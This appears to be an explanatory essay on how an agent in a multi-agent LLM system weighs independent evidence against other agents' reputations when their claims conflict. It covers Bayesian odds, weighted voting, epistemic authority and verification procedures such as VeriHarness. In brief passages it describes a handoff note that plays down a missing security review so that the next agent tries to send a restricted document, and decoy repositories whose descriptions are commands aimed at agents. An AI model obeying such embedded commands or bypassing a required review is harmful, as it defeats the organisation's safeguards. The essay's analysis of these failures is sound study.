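# How multi-agent systems should weigh evidence against reputation when settling conflicting claims

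## When two agents disagree and a third must decide

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that work on a shared task and exchange messages about it. In most current AI systems, each agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop and using tools such as web search, a file system or a database. Usually one agent acts on what the others report, for example by writing an answer, sending a payment or deleting a file. When two reports contradict each other, that agent has to decide which to believe. It can check the disputed claim, rely on how often each sender has been right before, or refer the dispute to someone with the authority to settle it.

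Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and condense what they find. The lead agent then writes the answer from their reports. When Anthropic asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, this system found the answers by splitting up the job, while a single agent searching one step at a time failed. However, the company's multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat. A lead agent that repeated every search to check the results would lose much of the benefit of delegating, so it has to accept many of the subagents' findings on trust.

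### What reaches the receiver

The lead agent never sees most of its subagents' work. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that, in the company's toolkit for developers, a subagent's intermediate results stay inside the subagent and "only its final message returns to the parent". A subagent can read dozens of files and send back a paragraph without the files themselves. This is deliberate, because the files would otherwise crowd the lead agent's context, the text a model can take in at one time.

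Agents from different organisations see even less of each other. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for delegating work between agents, treats the other agent as opaque. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the delegating agent gets a card describing the other agent, a task ID, and the task's successive states and output. It does not get the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

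Agents often report a conclusion as a bare assertion, such as "the backup can be restored", with no log attached and no hint of doubt. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that a sender can produce the same message from very different internal states. An agent that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure may send identical sentences, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. They call the result confidence laundering, where a shaky decision looks sound after the handoff because a fluent answer or a well-formed database query looks finished. In every model they evaluated, the receiving side was less overconfident when a signal of the sender's uncertainty came with the message. They still regard a single confidence number as a partial remedy, since it can warn the receiver that a message is risky without showing where the risk lies or what to do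 about it.

Some designs attach a probability to each agent's verdict. In the prompts of *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a central fact-checking agent must use its peers' reports to judge whether a claim is true. Each report contains the sender's identifier, a verdict of 0 or 1, a probability and a short justification. The prompt instructs the central agent to reason on the merits and avoid following the majority. The probability is the sender's own estimate for its verdict, and the report has no field for how often that sender has been right.

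Messages also change as agents pass them on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a document that may leave a company only after a security review. A reviewing agent finds that the approval is missing. The handoff note mentions the gap but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent, working from the note, tries to send the document. This can happen without any agent lying. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) cites an analysis by Cemri and colleagues (2025) that attributes a large share of multi-agent failures to information lost or misread between agents. In one common memory design, each new summary draws on the previous one, so an early error can persist.

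Agents can easily contradict each other without acting in bad faith. Anthropic found that agents with identical starting points take different routes, one searching three sources where another searches ten. They may also be answering different questions. Early on, the lead agent gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others looked into the supply chains of 2025. Reports like these could disagree about how severe the shortage is even if each is accurate about its own year. The sources differ in quality too. Human testers noticed that early agents preferred web pages built to rank high in search results over academic papers that ranked lower.

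### The running example and its terms

Suppose a company's agent, the receiver, must decide whether to delete a customer's old records. The company allows the deletion only if it has a restorable backup and the customer's consent. Two other agents, A and B, have looked into both conditions and disagree about both.

| Question | Agent A (95 of 100 past claims correct) | Agent B (3 of 4 past claims correct) | Can the receiver check? |
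|---|---|---|---|
| Can the backup be restored? | Yes | No | Yes, by a trial restore |
| Did the customer consent in a phone call that nobody recorded? | Yes | No | No |

The receiver does the trial restore by copying the backup to a spare machine and trying to open the records. It has no similar way to check the phone call, because there is no recording or transcript and it can't reach the customer in time. Counting votes doesn't help with one agent on each side. If the receiver sides with A and A is wrong on both points, the company will destroy the only usable copy of records that the customer never agreed to lose.

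A *claim* is a statement one agent sends another that is either true or false. "The backup can be restored" is a claim, but "we should delete the records" is a recommendation, which the receiver has to break down into the claims it rests on. *Independent evidence* is evidence the receiver obtains without relying on the sender or the sender's sources. The trial restore is independent evidence, but rereading the status page where A got its answer is not, because if the page is wrong, both A and the receiver will be wrong.

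*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes exactly how evidence can bear on a claim. Let σ be the set of all situations that could have produced the agent's observations, and let φ be the set of all situations in which the claim is true. If all of σ lies inside φ (σ ⊆ φ), the observations show that the claim is true. If σ and φ share no situations (σ ∩ φ = ∅), the observations show that it is false. Otherwise the claim remains open. Before the trial restore, σ includes situations with a sound backup and situations with a corrupt one, so A's claim about the backup is open. A successful restore rules out the corrupt ones. In practice, the evidence is often less conclusive. A restore can also fail because the spare machine ran out of disk space, so a failure makes a corrupt backup more probable without proving it.

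On the consent question, σ contains both possibilities, and nothing the receiver can feasibly do will remove either. A's statement about the call is therefore an *unverifiable claim*, one the receiver cannot check with the time and resources it has. The label depends on the receiver's situation as much as on the claim. With another week and a working telephone number, the receiver might be able to check the same statement easily.

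*Reputation* is a summary of how often a sender's past claims were right. Some papers call it standing, credibility or trust. A's figure is 95% and B's is 75%, though four claims are too few for a reliable percentage. *Reputation weighting* means giving a claim more or less weight according to its sender's reputation, which is reasonable. *Deference* means accepting a claim because of who made it, beyond what the sender's record justifies. Even if A's record carries over unchanged to new questions, A will get one claim in twenty wrong. A receiver can use A's record by giving its claims more weight, but it is deferring if it treats them as certain and deletes the records. *Arbitration* means handing a dispute to a third party whose decision the disputing agents must accept.

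The arithmetic of belief needs three quantities. A *probability* runs from 0 to 1. *Odds* express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1 and a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* of a report or a test result is how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false:

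likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

If a test passes 90 of every 100 true claims and 10 of every 100 false ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it turns even odds that a claim is true into odds of 9 to 1. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so it should not change the receiver's odds.

### Evidence over standing

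In *The Civilization Framework*, a September 2026 preprint, Guangjun Liu proposes an order for using the three methods. The framework concerns people who each have their own set of AI agents, and the messages sent between agents with different owners. Liu's opening example is an installation guide that one engineer's assistant writes and another engineer's assistant has to use. The guide omits the local configuration and the exact software versions, which only the first side can see.

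Section 6.3 calls the rule "evidence over standing". Where the receiver can gather independent evidence, it settles the claim by checking it against that evidence and ignores the sender's standing. In Liu's account, the receiver falls back on standing only for claims about the sender's private environment and claims that would take more resources to check than anyone will commit. Even then, standing is "a discount rate, not a verdict", so the receiver may give a claim less weight because of its sender but can't settle the claim by standing alone. High-stakes claims that cannot be verified go to arbitration, whatever the reputation of the agents on either side.

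Among agents with the same owner, Liu's "standing" combines how much of the owner's stored memory an agent can read, a level of trust based on its behaviour, and whether a human must approve its actions. Between agents with different owners, the receiving owner's policy determines standing from the two sides' shared record. A's 95 correct claims out of 100 would be one factor in its standing.

In the example, the receiver runs the trial restore first. If the records will not open and the receiver can rule out a fault in the test, B was right about the backup, despite A's longer and better record. The company's rule then forbids the deletion, and the receiver doesn't need to settle the consent question. If the restore succeeds, the decision depends on the phone call. A's reputation might be enough for a minor choice, such as which customers to ring first, but deleting records without consent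 is serious, so under Liu's rule the receiver passes the decision to an arbitrator.

Liu puts evidence first because reputation can also mislead. Weighting claims by reputation is better than believing whichever message arrived first, since it takes into account which agents have been right. But the system may then defer to reputable agents the way it would have deferred to the earliest one. Liu leaves open whether a system can keep such weighting tied to evidence.

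All of this is one author's design proposal. It draws on a multi-agent system that Liu runs daily, in which two sides sometimes had receipts for the same message but recorded different judgments of what it meant. The preprint's exploratory experiment covers a single model. It varies the receiver's tools and the order of arrival but not the senders' reputations, so the proposed ordering remains untested. Liu also gives no formula for the discount, deliberately leaving each owner to decide how to score reputation.

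Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Context Learning* that when a receiver cannot tell from the current exchange whether a claim is correct, it should consider who is speaking, because past reliability is often easier to infer than the validity of a single piece of reasoning. On that view, the receiver can use A's track record to judge what happened in the unrecorded call, whereas Liu's rule would not let the receiver decide that question.

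## How much a report is worth next to a piece of evidence

To compare A's long record with the outcome of a trial restore, the receiver has to measure both on the same scale. The likelihood ratio provides one, because it applies to anything the receiver can observe, including the fact that A said yes. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, the receiver takes the odds it gave the claim beforehand and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of the new observation:

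odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A source that is right with probability r, whether a claim is true or false, says yes with probability r if the claim is true and 1 − r if it is false. Its yes therefore has a likelihood ratio of r/(1 − r), and its no has a ratio of (1 − r)/r. If a source is right only 20% of the time, its yes divides the odds that the claim is true by 4, so it is a reason to doubt the claim.

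The likelihood ratios of several reports multiply if the sources err independently, meaning that one source is no more likely to be wrong when another is wrong.

### The backup question in numbers

The receiver starts at even odds that the backup is sound and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each agent's record. Without that correction, an agent with four right answers and no mistakes would have infinite odds of being right, and no evidence could outweigh its report. A's record of 95 right and 5 wrong becomes 96:6, or 16:1, and B's record of 3 right and 1 wrong becomes 4:2, or 2:1. In this example, the trial restore gives the right answer 99% of the time, whether the backup is sound or corrupt.

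| What the receiver learns | Effect on the odds | Odds that the backup can be restored | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 1:1 | 50% |
| A says yes | × 16 | 16:1 | 94% |
| B says no | ÷ 2 | 8:1 | 89% |
| The trial restore fails | ÷ 99 | 8:99 | about 7.5% |

Before the test, A's better record puts its claim well ahead, but one failed restore reverses that. Even if A had made 197 claims without a mistake, its "yes" would only have brought the final odds back to 1:1. If the restore had succeeded, the odds would have risen to 792:1.

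Under Liu's rule, the receiver ignores both agents' reputations once it can check the claim, so the failed test would leave the claim's probability at 1%. Multiplying in the two reports as well gives 7.5%, and the receiver shouldn't delete the records in either case. The gap is much wider with a poor test. If the restore were right only 90% of the time, a failure would leave the probability at 47% with the reports and 10% without them. Liu's rule is a good shortcut when the check is strong, but otherwise it discards useful information.

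The starting odds matter just as much. If 99 of every 100 backups at this company are sound, the receiver should start at 99:1 in favour of the backup. After both reports and a failed restore, the odds would still be 8:1 in its favour, so the receiver would have good reason to suspect the test and run it again.

### Sources that err more in one direction

The formula r/(1 − r) is wrong for a source that makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. If 95 of 100 backups are sound, an agent that calls every backup sound without looking has the same record as A, 95 right and 5 wrong. But it is just as likely to call a corrupt backup sound, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the backup is sound.

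The receiver therefore needs two rates for each source. The true positive rate (tpr) is how often the source says yes when the claim is true, and the false positive rate (fpr) is how often it says yes when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is tpr/fpr for a yes and (1 − tpr)/(1 − fpr) for a no. For example, if a monitoring agent passes 99% of sound backups but also half of the corrupt ones, its yes only about doubles the odds that a backup is sound, while its no divides them by 50. A single accuracy percentage would make that agent's yes seem like stronger evidence than it is, and its no seem much weaker.

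### Votes weighted by log-odds

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Let xᵢ be +1 if source i says the claim is true and −1 if it says the claim is false. For independent sources that err equally in both directions,

ln(odds afterwards) = ln(odds beforehand) + Σ xᵢ ln(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ))

When the starting odds are even, the first term on the right is zero, and the claim is more likely true than false whenever the sum is positive. This is a weighted vote in which each source's weight is the logarithm of its odds of being right. A's weight is ln 16, about 2.77, and B's is ln 2, about 0.69. The difference is 2.08, or ln 8, which matches the earlier odds of 8:1.

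In *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) restate their 1982 theorem that no other neutral voting rule picks the right answer more often than this one. A neutral rule is one that reverses its decision if every vote is reversed. The theorem assumes two equally probable answers and voters who judge independently and want the same outcome.

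If A says yes, it takes four independent agents with B's record, all saying no, to cancel A's report exactly, because each has odds of 2:1 and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. With only two such agents, A should decide alone, since its odds of 16:1 exceed their combined odds of 4:1. A simple majority vote among the three would be right about 86% of the time, compared with 94% for A alone.

Broelemann, Gottron and Kasneci (2018), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Robust and Fast Latent Truth Discovery*, give the weight for sources that err unequally:

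w = ln(tpr/(1 − tpr)) − ln(fpr/(1 − fpr))

This formula codes a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and a separate constant includes the starting odds and a correction for each source's error rates. If a source errs equally in both directions, its weight w is twice its weight in the earlier formula. The doubling comes only from the coding, because the distance from −1 to +1 is twice the distance from 0 to 1.

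When every source is equally reliable, all the weights are the same and the best rule is a simple majority. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 covers this case for a group choosing between two answers. If each member judges independently and is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each member is right two times in three, the majority is right 74% of the time in a group of 3, 88% of the time in a group of 11, and almost always in a group of 101. Asking more agents is therefore a good way to settle a dispute only if the agents are independent.

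### When the sender's identity stops mattering

A's record stands in for reasons that the receiver cannot see, so it matters much less once A shares those reasons. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent, each of whom makes a surprising statement about rocks. A listener who hears only the statements might reasonably give the geologist's a 90% probability and the teenager's 10%. But if both present equally good technical cases, the references check out, and the listener can follow all of it, the geologist has at best a minor advantage.

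Probability theory calls this screening off. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time while it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should put it at 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. An expert's belief is connected to the truth in a similar way. The truth of a claim tends to produce evidence and arguments, and those lead the expert to believe it. Once the listener has the argument, the expert's belief adds nothing:

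P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

If A concluded from a system log that the backup was sound, and the receiver reads and understands the same log, the receiver can drop A's report and reputation from the calculation. But A never saw the result of the trial restore, so that result doesn't replace A's reasons for saying yes, and the receiver still multiplies by A's factor of 16.

Screening off fails when some of the sender's evidence is private. The receiver can learn what A knows about the unrecorded phone call only from A's own account. Even a word-for-word quotation from the customer is another claim by A, so its value depends on A's reliability. If the two agents' records carry over to questions of consent, the odds that the customer agreed during the call are also 8:1. That leaves more than one chance in ten that the customer never agreed, and the receiver has no test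 that could change the odds.

Some relevant evidence can also stay private without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, so its expertise contributes something that its stated case doesn't show. The economist Robin Hanson added in a comment that stated arguments are often only a small part of what convinced the person making them. Similarly, an agent that sends its log may have left out an earlier run that contradicted its claim.

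The other failure occurs when the receiver has the evidence but lacks the skill to judge it. A page of disk error codes might settle the matter for a storage engineer. To a receiver that can't read the codes, a page from a sound disk and one from a corrupt disk look alike, so the page has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A's interpretation then gives the receiver information it can't get from the page, and the receiver can use A's record to decide how much to rely on that interpretation. But the receiver may not realize that it lacks the skill. In 2024 a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that popular cranks succeed because their audiences wrongly think they can follow the technical arguments. Such receivers would do better to rely more on the expert's record and less on their own reading.

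### Counting the same thing twice

If a receiver holds both A's report and the log behind it, and the report only repeats what the log shows, the two together are worth 16:1. A receiver that multiplies them as if they were separate gets 256:1, which B's no reduces to 128:1. After a failed restore, the odds would be 128:99, so the receiver would still think the backup was probably sound, at about 56%, when the correct figure is 7.5%. The error comes entirely from counting the log twice, since the receiver has judged both the test and A's record correctly.

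The same error can arise when one agent repeats another. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes an oncologist, Matilda, who was off duty when a patient's scans arrived. A colleague, Nancy, read them and told her only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer, and Matilda then stated it to the patient as her own judgment. Lackey objects that an expert who flatly asserts something ought to be able to answer questions about it, and Matilda can't. The case also shows the problem with counting reports. A patient who heard from both doctors might think two oncologists had reached the diagnosis, when only one had looked at the scans.

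Agents that share a source without copying each other are harder to handle, because their reports are only partly independent. Suppose a status page is right 95% of the time, for sound and corrupt backups alike, and several agents each read it and misreport its answer 1% of the time. If one agent reports that the backup is sound, the likelihood ratio is about 16:1. If two agents do, multiplying their ratios gives more than 250:1, but the true ratio is just under 19:1, because the second report mostly rules out the small chance that the first agent misread the page. No number of agents can raise the ratio above 19:1, which is the page's own ratio of 95 to 5.

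For this reason Condorcet's near-certainty rarely applies to real groups. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call his independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a replacement theorem with more defensible premises, in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. Among the readers of the status page, for example, the majority's chance of being right approaches 95% as the group grows but never exceeds it. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that there is a basic tension between making voters competent and keeping them independent. Sending every agent to the best available status page would make each one more accurate, but they would all be wrong on the same occasions.

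Nitzan and Paroush prove that a group whose members vote independently does at least as well as one where some members adjust their votes to others' views, provided each member's skill is held fixed and the best voting rule is used. If the followers only copy, the best rule gives them no weight and keeps the log-odds weights for the rest. This result supports secret ballots, which make copying harder.

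An exception arises when the group must decide by simple majority. In the example of A and two agents with B's record, the majority is right 86% of the time when all three judge independently. If the two weaker agents copy A, it is right 94% of the time, because A then decides every vote. Copying helps here only because a simple majority is a bad rule for this group, since it gives the weaker agents' votes as much weight as A's.

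The receiver often doesn't know who has copied whom. Broelemann and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial datasets in which some sources copied part of their claims from others. All the methods they compared, including their own, became less accurate as copying increased, because they all assumed that sources were independent.

### Whether an expert's word replaces one's own reasons

Some philosophers think that a person who consults a genuine authority should not weigh evidence in this way. Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that an authority's testimony gives the listener a preemptive reason, one that replaces the listener's other reasons for or against the belief. She adapted the idea from Joseph Raz's account of political authority. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against being late. The driver still has the other reasons, but they play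 no part in the decision. Lackey describes this as the authority's word "normatively" screening off everything else. Yudkowsky argues the reverse, that having the evidence makes the speaker irrelevant.

The main argument for replacement is Raz's, which Lackey quotes and calls the Track Record Argument. It concerns someone who knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do on some range of questions. They first make up their own mind, then give the authority's answer extra weight whenever the two disagree. Their error rate falls to the authority's in cases where the extra weight settles the matter, but Raz says it stays at their own higher rate where their own view still wins. They can match the authority throughout only by adopting its answer every time.

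Raz assumes that "there is no other relevant information available", and the argument's conclusion depends on this assumption. If the receiver only ever has hunches that are right 70% of the time, their ratio of 7:3 never outweighs A's 16:1, so weighing and replacing lead to the same decisions.

The two methods give different results when the strength of the receiver's evidence varies. Suppose the receiver can run a test that is right 99% of the time, but only on one question in ten. If it trusts the test on those questions and A on the rest, its error rate on the tested questions falls from about 6% to 1%. When the test and A contradict each other, the odds are 99:16 that the test is right, a probability of about 86%. Raz's argument goes wrong here because it applies a person's usual error rate to cases in which they have unusually good evidence.

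Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and the subject predicts the next colour. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about 75% of trials, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). She and Raz take this as a reason to follow an expert every time. But someone weighing the evidence correctly would put the odds of green at 3:1 on every trial and always predict it, as the rats do. People score lower because they match their guesses to the frequencies. Lackey likewise replies that a listener can treat an authority's word as strong enough to outweigh everything else and get the same score without replacing any reasons. She adds that some policies would do even better, such as following the authority except when what it says is highly doubtful.

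That exception is a problem for replacement. Zagzebski accepts that a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may lose the status of an authority. Lackey points out that the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by comparing it with what they already know about pills, which is weighing evidence. Replacement also gives no usable answer when two authorities contradict each other, because the listener would have to choose between them without weighing one against the other. The receiver is in this situation if A and B both count as authorities. If only A does, the receiver ignores both B's report and the failed restore, and goes on believing A at 16:1.

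Replacing one's own evidence with an agent's report can go wrong even when the two agree. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argues that the problems with replacement become especially serious when the listener already shares the authority's view. If a successful restore had put the receiver at 99:1 and A then said yes as well, replacing the test result with A's word would lower the odds to 16:1, making the receiver less confident even though a reliable agent had agreed.

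Replacement works better when the listener's own judgment is the problem. Lackey grants the appeal of an example in which she knows that she is poor at recognising sexism and that a colleague is very good at it. If she weighs the colleague's verdict against her own impressions, she uses the same faulty judgment to do the weighing. The arithmetic also depends on the receiver knowing how reliable it is. A receiver whose hunches are right 70% of the time, but which treats them as right 99% of the time, will overrule A whenever the two disagree, so it will be right 70% of the time when it could have been right 94% of the time. An agent that can't estimate its own error rate may do better to adopt A's answer on questions where it has only a hunch, but this doesn't justify discarding a test whose error rate it knows.

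In *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*, Himma quotes a narrower statement by Raz, that an authority's decision is meant to replace "the reasons on which it depends". As advice about belief, this is close to the rule against double counting. If A has already taken the receiver's evidence into account and reports a well-founded probability, the receiver should adopt that figure without counting its own evidence again. A bare yes from A is less useful, since it doesn't show whether the case was close. A's yes cannot replace the failed restore, because A's answer never depended on that evidence.

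Lackey holds that an expert is an adviser whose word the listener should always weigh with the rest of the evidence, as jurors do with opposing expert witnesses. In *To preempt or not to preempt* she rejects the view that listeners should always add an authority's reasons to their own, and also the view that they should always replace their own reasons with the authority's. This leaves room for evidence that the listener and the authority share. Others still defend replacement in some form. Hexsel defends a restricted version in which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority in only a limited range of cases, and *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends the authority view against Lackey's criticisms.

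Lackey suggests that people who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can still judge who explains the matter more clearly and answers questions more thoughtfully. This probably transfers poorly to language models, because a model can write a clear, patient explanation of a false claim about as easily as of a true one. If it does so equally often in both cases, the quality of the explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1. The explanation helps only where it gives the receiver something to check, such as the name of the log file or the command that A ran.

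## Checking a disputed claim against independently gathered evidence

A log file or a command gives the receiver something to test. But a receiver that reads sender A's explanation first may look only where A looked, and then mistake its agreement with A for independent confirmation. Liu's framework and two checking systems from September and October 2026 each cover part of a procedure that reduces this risk. In this procedure, the receiver isolates the disputed statement, investigates it and records its own answer before reading the senders' findings. If the answers differ, it runs the check most likely to distinguish between them, rejects any claim the result contradicts and records any remaining disagreement.

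### Recording an answer before seeing the sender's

The receiver first makes sure that both reports answer the same question. "The backup can be restored" could mean that the files open, or that they contain every record up to last night. Omissions also count as differences, even when the reports don't contradict each other, as when A's report covers the customer's invoices and B's leaves them out.

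Liu then has the sender split its message into two layers. The question layer states what the receiver has to judge and the facts it needs to investigate. The findings layer holds the sender's evidence and conclusion, and the receiver opens it only after recording a *sealed answer* of its own. For example, if a supplier's agent moves a delivery date, the question layer includes the new date, and the customer's agent works out how the change affects its own project before reading the supplier's view. The sealed answer goes into a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, so anyone can later check what the receiver concluded independently. After opening the findings, the receiver records whether it agrees and why.

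This resembles the first round of the Delphi method for polling experts, in which each expert answers alone before seeing what the others think. Liu argues that two separate investigations can both be wrong, but that their errors will be uncorrelated, which makes a disagreement between them informative. This is too optimistic, because sealing stops the receiver from copying the sender but doesn't prevent errors that come from a source or tool they both used.

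Suppose A and B send their reports in this form, so the receiver knows only that they disagree about the backup. It runs a trial restore, which fails, and seals the answer "no". Then it opens the findings and sees that A relied on the status page, while B ran a trial restore on the same spare machine the receiver used, whose disk was almost full. The two failures may have the same cause, so together they provide little more evidence than either one alone.

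### Choosing the check that separates the answers

The two remaining explanations are that the backup is corrupt and that the spare machine had no room for it. The receiver could do several things next, some of which would waste time.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, give a rule for choosing. VeriHarness is a program that has a language model check work the same model has produced. It takes ten attempts at one task, finds the claims on which they differ and tests those claims against the task's source files. The rule starts from how uncertain the checker is. If b(v) is the probability it currently gives to answer v, its uncertainty is the entropy

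H(b) = −Σ b(v) log₂ b(v)

which is 0 when the checker is certain and 1 bit when two answers are equally probable. The expected information gain of a check χ is the amount by which the check should reduce that uncertainty:

Gain(χ) = E[H(b) − H(b after the result of χ)]

E stands for the average over the results the check might give, each weighted by its probability. If the receiver gives the two explanations even odds, its options look like this:

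| Possible check | Result if the backup is corrupt | Result if the disk was full | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the status page again | "Sound" | "Sound" | 0 bits |
| Repeat the restore on the same machine | Fails | Fails | 0 bits |
| Open a sample of files directly (right 90% of the time) | Usually fails | Usually works | 0.53 bits |
| Restore to an empty machine (right 99% of the time) | Almost always fails | Almost always works | 0.92 bits |

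A check is useful only if its result could differ depending on which answer is right. Repeating the restore, as in the second row, would fail under either explanation, so the receiver would learn nothing. This mistake is tempting because repeating the restore feels like extra care.

In VeriHarness, Zhang and colleagues have the model judge qualitatively which check would be most informative, rather than calculate these figures. The formula therefore describes the aim, which the model may not achieve.

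After each check, VeriHarness removes the answers that the evidence e contradicts from the set V of candidates:

V ← {v ∈ V : v is consistent with e}

If the restore to the empty machine works, the receiver rejects the claim that the backup is corrupt. This rule is cruder than multiplying odds because it treats a 99% result as certain. That does little harm with a strong check, but with the sample of files, the rule would reject the right answer one time in ten. In that case, the receiver would do better to adjust its odds and run another test.

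The evidence may also rule out every candidate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a task to find a company's revenue for the 2025 financial year. Two attempts report 100 million from a draft of the accounts, and a third reports 120 million from the final version. The version history shows that this replaced the draft, so 120 million is the correct number, despite the majority. But all three attempts give the figure in dollars and the source file is in euros, so none is fully correct. VeriHarness records a new answer like this only if the evidence establishes it. Otherwise, it leaves the claim open.

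VeriHarness delivers a list of unresolved claims with the finished work. The document shows both readings where the format allows. A spreadsheet cell has room for only one, so it contains the reading the model selected, and the list marks the claim as unresolved.

In Liu's framework, agents with the same owner must converge on that owner's rules and commitments, because if they differ, at least one has misunderstood the owner. Agents with different owners may keep disagreeing, provided both sides record it. If they judge a commitment differently, both owners get the same side-by-side account of where the agents' records differ. If one side never replies, the log shows the proposal as unanswered, and the silence doesn't count as consent. Recording a disagreement about whether a backup is corrupt doesn't make both sides right, but it lets the next agent that reads the record know that the claim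 is still open.

### How much the procedure improves on a vote

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriHarness on five collections of long office tasks, including legal memos, financial spreadsheets and software fixes. They used two models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each checked its own work without an answer key. The scores are out of 100 and averaged over the five collections.

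| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Checker with the same files and tools but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing one attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt and correcting it | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| Best of the ten attempts, chosen with the answer key | 62.7 | 63.1 |

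Voting adds almost nothing. About half of VeriHarness's improvement from choosing among attempts comes from access to the files, and the rest comes from the procedure and a library of written checking instructions. VeriHarness still closes less than a third of the gap between a typical attempt and the best one available. In most tasks where the ten attempts differ in quality, there is a better one that the checker fails to pick or can't recognise.

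Voting is a weak way to settle individual claims. For one collection, Zhang and colleagues compared what ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 said on 1,692 points that the graders had marked. On the 775 points where the attempts differed, at least one had the right answer 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. A receiver that settles such disputes by choosing the most common answer will therefore be wrong more often than right.

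### Trying to refute the claim

Liu recommends that an agent verifying another's claim try to disprove it by default. An agent told to confirm that a backup is sound can stop at the first reassuring sign, such as a file of the right size. If it is told to show that the backup is corrupt, it has to keep looking, because a corrupt file can also be the right size.

Liu supports this with an anecdote from the multi-agent system behind the framework. An agent told to disprove a set of search results noticed a software repository whose popularity had risen suspiciously fast, and decoy repositories whose descriptions were really commands to download them. A reviewer told to confirm the same results had accepted them. Liu doesn't say how often this happens, or how often the sceptical agent raised a false alarm.

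VeriHarness gives a better measurement, though it tests more than the wording. One part of the program, the consensus challenger, takes claims that all ten attempts share, proposes ways each could be wrong, and tests those possibilities. When Zhang and colleagues switched off the part that handles disagreements and left only the challenger, the average score with Claude Opus 4.8 still rose from 49.6 to 52.6. In the collection where they compared the challenger's verdicts with the graders' marks, it never rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right.

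That low rate of false alarms is essential, because objections from an agent that rejects everything are no evidence. Suppose instead that a sceptical checker exposes 80% of false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. A rejection then divides the odds that the claim is true by 16, while survival multiplies them by 4.75 (0.95/0.20). Survival is limited evidence because the checker still misses one false claim in five. The receiver should also ask which test the claim failed, since an unsupported objection is just another claim.

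### When the evidence itself conflicts

A trial restore gives one result, but for many other claims the receiver must consult documents that contradict each other. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for this situation. Its example is a social media post claiming that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in deaths. A popular headline supports the post, while the journal that published the study says it showed no such thing. The post also combines two statements, that deaths rose and that vaccines were the cause, and the first can be true without the second.

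For each piece of evidence, CoVer asks a language model whether the item supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. The model also gives the item four scores from 0 to 1:

- directness, for whether it addresses the claim's central point;
- alignment, for whether it concerns the same people, dates, places and numbers;
- reliability, which takes in the authority of the source and any ratings by readers;
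- informativeness, which is low for headlines and for text that only repeats a rumour.

The item's quality q is the average of the four. CoVer adds up q separately for the supporting and refuting items, and the larger total wins. A tie counts as a refutation. If support wins, the model looks again at the supporting items that pass a minimum quality, and CoVer accepts the claim only if they establish it directly.

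The reputation of sources therefore matters again here, as part of one of the four scores. This is hard to avoid because, when two documents contradict each other and the receiver can't test either one directly, who published them is part of the evidence.

Adding up scores also counts copied evidence more than once, and Zhang and colleagues don't correct for this. They warn that false stories can spread faster than corrections and that methods based on frequency struggle with this, but CoVer's totals treat every item as separate. Three articles that all copy one press release, each with a quality of 0.4, total 1.2 and outweigh a study with a quality of 0.9. CoVer's second check may catch the problem if the copies support the claim, but not if they refute it, because CoVer rechecks only the claims it is about to accept.

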